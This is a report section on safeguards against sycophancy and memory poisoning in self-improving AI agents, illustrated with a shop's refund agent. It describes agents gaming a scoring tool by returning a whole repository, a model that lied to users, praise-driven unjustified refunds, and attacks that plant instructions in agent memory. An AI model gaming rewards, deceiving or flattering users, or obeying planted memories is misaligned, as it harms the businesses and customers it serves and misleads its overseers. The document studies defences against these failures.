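A company that can't redesign how its agent's model is trained can still control what feedback the agent receives, what the agent keeps in memory, which updates the company releases and what staff check afterwards. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these safeguards, mostly with planted memories or exact verdicts instead of customers' ratings, while other safeguards are only proposals.

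### Sorting feedback before the agent reads it

A customer of the online shop writes: "Five stars, so kind! By the way, your tracking link is dead." The agent needs to know about the dead link, so the shop can add this to the agent's memory once someone has checked it. The shop can keep the stars and the compliment in a separate database that only the quality staff read. The agent then can't discover for itself that customers prefer, say, shorter replies, so the staff have to notice such patterns and add them to its instructions.

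Someone should check a user's claim before it is saved, because memory software often saves what the user said without the reply. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief, then asked models a question on which that belief pointed to the wrong answer. They counted how often models that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, and 41.2% of the time when given the notes that Mem0, a commercial system, had extracted from it. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

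Mem0's notes had much the same effect whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief or argued against it. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues report that saving the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or summarizing the whole conversation, reduced the problem without worsening factual recall. Ignoring users' beliefs altogether would be a worse remedy, because when the user was right and the model had been wrong, stored memories led to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions.

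The shop can also hide ratings from the agent, but the software may still use them to choose which notes to retrieve. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that save a language model's grade with each piece of past work. An undeserved grade can give a note more influence in two ways: the software retrieves it more often, and the model trusts it more after reading the grade. The same mathematics applies to star ratings.

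Suppose a memory holds 80 notes about correct handling and 20 about unjustified refunds, and the software retrieves each note with a probability proportional to exp(score / 0.5), where the score is the note's star rating divided by five. If the notes about correct handling have 4.1 stars and the refund notes have 4.8, refund notes make up 25% of what the software retrieves, compared with 20% if ratings are ignored. Accurate scores, 1 for correct handling and 0 for unjustified refunds, would reduce that share to 3%. Removing ratings from the ranking therefore helps, but replacing them with a more accurate score helps more.

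Hiding star ratings only from the model may achieve less, because in Kwon's experiments, models copied past attempts largely regardless of the scores beside them.

### Checks that don't share the customer's mistake

A second check can improve a stored score only if their errors differ. Let r be the stored score, U the true value of the work, and V the score from the second check. The stored score's bias is b = r − U, and the check's error is ν = V − U. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a useful check has to follow U closely while ν has little correlation with b. If the check overrates the same notes as the stored score, giving it more weight doesn't help.

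Subtracting half a star from every rating doesn't help either, because the order of the notes stays the same. In the memories studied, the errors of stronger models, models from other families and panels of judges were not independent enough. For the shop, a second language model that reads the customer's delighted thanks could easily approve of the same needless refund. A script that compares the refund with the order record doesn't process the thanks, but it will make other mistakes, such as missing an exception that a manager approved by phone.

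Their method lowers the scores of memories that an independent signal flags as overrated. They tested it on BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent turns questions into database queries. With this method the agent got 56.9% right, compared with 54.0% when it relied on its own grades and 52.4% without a memory. Even with overrated memories, the agent did better than with none, at least on this task, where no customer's mood affected the grades.

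A measure based on outcomes can still have a loophole. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scoring tool that, for one day, rewarded agents for finding relevant material. An agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire code repository. The developer replaced the reward with one that also penalizes irrelevant material. Similarly, if the shop rewarded its agent whenever a customer didn't write again about the same parcel, the agent could earn the reward by making the shop harder to contact.

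The shop can also limit how much any one person's ratings count. If each of a customer's n ratings has a weight of 1/n, 200 ratings from one account together count as much as a single rating from another. This makes feedback poisoning harder, because the attacker needs more accounts. It doesn't help with a preference that most customers share, such as liking refunds. It also gives less weight to each rating from regular customers, who may know the service best, so the shop should exempt factual corrections that its staff have confirmed.

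### Write rules in "Learning on the Job"

The banking agent that Tablan and colleagues tested couldn't save anything to memory until a conversation was over and it had received the verdict. If it tried to write a note earlier, the software acknowledged the request but didn't store the note. This kept confident mistakes out of its memory.

After a failure, an agent that had received only the verdict could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. Its instructions stated that it didn't know the correct answer and should not guess. An agent that had received the correct solution had to save it as a rule, and the software rejected any version that left out a decisive detail, such as the name of a bank card. A note could state a fee or a condition only if a tool had returned that fact during the conversation.

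The bank's policy documents took precedence over the agent's memory wherever the two conflicted. The agent also had to treat an old note as incorrect if it had supported a failed approach, however authoritative the note sounded.

Because the researchers tested these rules together, their results don't show how much each contributed. With the memory, the agent still solved most of the tasks it could already solve. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large had solved at least once without a memory, it solved 11 when learning from verdicts and 10 when learning from corrections. The differences could be due to chance.

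The rule about failures becomes risky if star ratings determine what counts as a failure. Suppose a customer demands a refund for a parcel that is due tomorrow, the agent correctly refuses, and the customer leaves one star. The software would count this as a failure, and the agent would write something like "when a customer wants a refund before the delivery date, do not refuse", which amounts to an instruction to pay the refund.

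Giving policy documents precedence over notes also works only when the two conflict. The note "Refunds satisfy customers with late parcels" is probably true and contradicts no refund rule. The shop would need a policy that also forbids the agent to offer refunds nobody has asked for.

*MemAdapter* (2026) similarly argues that even correct memories can cause sycophancy, so removing false ones isn't enough. Its method uses counterfactual reasoning to check each retrieved memory for this risk, has the model reconsider how much that memory should count in the current task, and bases the answer on suitable evidence. The paper reports improvements on three benchmarks. An accurate note about a justified refund for a late parcel could still mislead the shop's agent when the next parcel isn't late.

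A persona file needs stricter protection than ordinary notes because the software loads it in every session. The shop can deny the agent write access to this file, as Wilson's team did on Moltbook. Shao and colleagues recommend human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety constraints.

### References, not rules

Shao and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction to the prompt that the agent should treat its memories as "for reference only" and make its own decision based on the current context. In their cases built to tempt agents with past ratings, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, a useful but partial gain for one added instruction.

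The same approach helped their coding agent, which had refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a memory. The instruction raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the drop. The agent still solved 60% of 50 ordinary programming tasks. There was no sign of a large loss in performance, though a test that small could miss a loss of a few percentage points. The researchers say the instruction reduces the symptoms without removing their cause.

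Tablan's system takes nearly the opposite approach. Before an important action, its agent must follow any verified rule it has retrieved or explain why the rule doesn't apply. The two approaches can be combined if the software records where each note came from. A rule confirmed by a database check can be binding, while a lesson from a customer's rating should remain a suggestion. If the shop labelled every note as a suggestion, it could lose some of the benefit of verified corrections. Neither study tested this combination.

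### What the SSGM framework proposes

Lam and colleagues propose a more elaborate set of checks called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). Software between the agent and its memory controls both reading and writing. They have not built or tested SSGM.

When the agent proposes a change ΔM to its memory, the software checks it against a set of protected facts, M_core, and rejects it if it contradicts them. When the agent reads from memory, the software finds the most relevant notes, then removes any that the current user has no right to see, that are too old, or that lack proof of a trusted source.

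The framework also keeps an editable memory, which the agent works from, and a permanent log of the original events. The software periodically compares the two and corrects the memory. If each change adds an error of at most ε, the error after T changes could reach Tε. Correcting the memory every N changes limits the error to about Nε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With a correction every 20 changes, the limit after 1,000 changes would be roughly a fiftieth of the limit without corrections. The proof assumes that each correction works well, which may be the hardest thing to achieve.

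The log would help with one of the shop's problems. When repeated summaries have reduced a note to "offer a refund for parcel problems", the original conversation still shows how late the parcel was. But it also includes the five-star rating, so restoring the facts doesn't remove the bias in the ratings, and the refund lesson would still pass the check for contradictions.

Lam and colleagues predict that the framework will limit drift and reduce the risk of harmful instructions and private data passing between users, but that its checks will slow writing to memory. They leave these predictions for others to test. They also warn that strict checks could stop an agent from learning about real changes. If a customer moves house, for example, the new address contradicts the old one, and software that always protects established facts would reject it.

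### Supervising and testing new weights

A company that updates a model can try to improve the training before it tests the result. Shi and colleagues tried *ANCHOR* on small models that train on their own tasks. Another language model comments on the tasks, reasoning, answers and test results, identifying problems without giving the answers. The software then adds a summary of the comments to the prompt for later steps. Williams's filters instead discarded harmful examples, but training sometimes still rewarded subtler harm.

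The comments helped Qwen3-8B most, raising its resistance to the shortcuts in Shao's test to 73.2%, compared with 43.9% when a fixed prompt replaced them. Its average coding score fell from 65.5 to 64.6, and its mathematics score barely changed. In the other five models, resistance rose by 0 to 24.4 percentage points. Comments on test results were the most effective, and each increase in the frequency of comments helped less than the last.

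Before releasing an update, the shop should test the new model with the memory it will use in deployment. The tests need to include situations where the agent could earn approval by doing the wrong thing, because Williams's booking model lied to users and still scored normally on standard sycophancy tests.

Release tests also need enough cases to rule out a high failure rate. If an agent gives no unjustified refunds in ten tests, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it gives none in 300 tests, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

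Like an anchor penalty, the comparison needs a fixed version of the agent, or small increases that each pass the test can add up.

At least one measure should stay out of training, such as an audit of refunds by the finance department. If the model trains on the audit results, a better score may mean only that it has learned what the auditors look for. Using the audit to choose between versions also makes it less independent. If the shop tests 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.9 standard errors above average purely by chance. A fresh audit after the choice would correct this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests giving one measure to a group that doesn't release the agent, which would also reduce the temptation to overlook a bad result.

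Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, automatic safety tests before a change takes effect, and a rollback procedure that the company has already tried. They present these as a deployment checklist and report no experiments on them. For the shop, a rollback should restore the memory along with the weights. Otherwise the older model would read the notes the faulty one wrote.

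### OpenAI's launch changes after April 2025

Before the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but mainly to track progress. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is staff members' impressions.

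OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, volunteers would try a model early and give direct feedback. The company said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which should help outsiders trace a change in behaviour to a particular release.

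The power to block a release might have stopped the April update, but only if someone had acted on the expert testers' vague unease. The company made these commitments in May 2025, and the post gives no evidence of how well they work. The company also has to accept that mistaken impressions will sometimes delay a good update.

### Comparing runs with and without a memory

After release, the shop can test how the agent's memory affects its behavior by deleting parts of it. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) used this method to check a model that scores how valuable an agent's memories are. Deleting the highest-scoring entries reduced performance by 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 for random entries and 0.8 for the lowest-scoring ones. An earlier version of the scoring model had passed a correlation test but failed this one. If the agent followed the refund rules more closely after the shop deleted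 the best-rated notes, that would be good evidence that star ratings were a bad guide to which notes to keep.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, look for the individual memory that causes a harmful action. They call such an effect "memory drift", although it can happen in a single step. Their comparison works as follows:

1. Just before an action, the software saves the agent's situation, including the memories it has retrieved.
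2. It lets the agent continue to the end of the task.
3. It returns to the saved point and has a language model rewrite one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the useful facts. The agent then continues under otherwise matching conditions.
4. It checks whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or turned a failed task into a success.

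The software repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority answer to each of the four questions. With four retrieved memories, every action needs four alternative runs per repetition, which is far too slow while a customer is waiting. Pan and colleagues therefore ran the comparisons in advance and trained a small model to predict the four answers from what is known before the action. During live use, if a memory's highest predicted risk exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

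On the Mem2ActBench benchmark, DriftGuard reduced the success rate of attacks that planted open instructions in the agent's memory from 46.7% with no defence to 5.3%. For attacks that lay dormant until a particular topic came up, the rate fell from 77.4% to 3.3%. Under the open attacks, the agent also completed 77.3% of its proper tasks, up from 47.7%. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, while the next fastest defence in the comparison added 6.19 seconds.

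The detector flags many harmless memories. In the hardest detection test, about 4% of memories were harmful. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the detector caught 55% of the harmful memories at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would therefore flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. This is tolerable only because DriftGuard rewrites suspect memories instead of deleting them. When the researchers set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed.

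All of this concerns malicious memories. A well-rated refund note would be harder to catch because it contains no hostile instruction to remove. DriftGuard's training data also come from changing one memory at a time, a limitation that Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If the shop's agent retrieves four refund notes and any one of them is enough to prompt a refund, changing one makes no difference, so the comparison flags none of them. To detect a habit spread over many notes, the shop has to change what the notes have in common.

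### A planted-praise test

What the refund notes have in common is the customers' approval. The shop can therefore plant praise in a copy of the agent's memory, which extends the earlier test for implicit reward from a single note to the whole memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) provides a close model for such a test. It put the same factual question to an agent with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer, and found that the added memory reduced accuracy. Because it added the whole memory, the comparison can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of the content. A planted-praise test keeps the content and the outcomes fixed:

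1. The shop copies its agent into a test system where refunds don't move any money.
2. Staff choose 20 past conversations in which the agent gave an unjustified refund and the outcome is known. They prepare three versions of each, ending with praise, a complaint or a neutral remark.
3. The shop's ordinary memory software processes each set of 20 separately, which produces three memories.
4. The agent answers the same 400 new messages with each memory. None of the messages justifies a refund.
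5. Staff count the refunds.

Suppose the agent gives refunds in 12% of cases after praise and 7% after the neutral remarks. The difference is five percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly one to nine if the answers are independent. The odds of a refund are 1.8 times as high after praise. The shop should repeat the test with other conversations and build each memory more than once, because the software may summarize the same conversation differently each time.

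Staff have to put the praise in the original conversation, because it may affect what the software writes down. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, extracting notes accounted for much of the increase in sycophancy. Staff can then repeat the test with identical finished notes and change only the star ratings. If the effect disappears, it came from the summaries or how the software ranked the notes.

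A parallel test should plant a useful fact, such as the dead tracking link, and check that the agent still acts on it. Otherwise an agent that ignored all feedback would pass. Shapira's experiments suggest this is a real risk, since prompts that made models defer less to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

The same idea works for the other routes. To test the context window, the staff can add praise to the current conversation without saving it. To test the weights, they can train two copies of the model on the same deployment traces, one with the real ratings and one with the ratings randomly reassigned. Training costs much more, so it makes sense to start with a small run. If ratings are already an official part of the reward, the shop should expect the copies to differ, and the refund audit can show whether the difference is harmful. In that case, decoupled approval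 is one way to change the training.

### Safeguards by route

| Route | Safeguard | Evidence | Cost in lost learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Remove praise and scores, keep checked facts | Mathematical argument, no direct test with customers' praise | The agent can't learn tastes from approval |
| Context window | Treat memories as references | Shao and colleagues: unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4% | No loss found on 50 coding tasks |
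| Memory | Save both sides of a conversation | Bensal and colleagues: less sycophancy in simulated conversations | Factual recall did not suffer |
| Memory | Write after the verdict, record only what to avoid after an uncorrected failure, give policy documents precedence | Tablan and colleagues: tested together, with exact verdicts | Guesses about what would have worked go unrecorded, even good ones |
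| Memory | Correct scores with an independent check | Asadolahi and colleagues: 56.9% correct, against 54.0% with self-grading | Notes that the check wrongly marks down lose influence |
| Memory | SSGM's checks on writing and reading | Lam and colleagues: proposed, not tested | The memory may reject real changes |
| Memory | Detect and rewrite harmful notes | Pan and colleagues: attack success fell from 46.7% to 5.3% in one test, with malicious notes only | Rewriting too many notes removes useful content |
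| Weights | Comments from a separate model during training | Shi and colleagues: resistance to shortcuts rose in five of six models | Small losses on some coding and mathematics scores |
| Weights | Held-out tests, rollback and the power to block a launch | OpenAI adopted launch blocking, with no published measure of its effect | Good updates arrive late or not at all |
| All three | Planted-praise test | Proposed here by analogy with *MemSyco-Bench* | None from the test itself |
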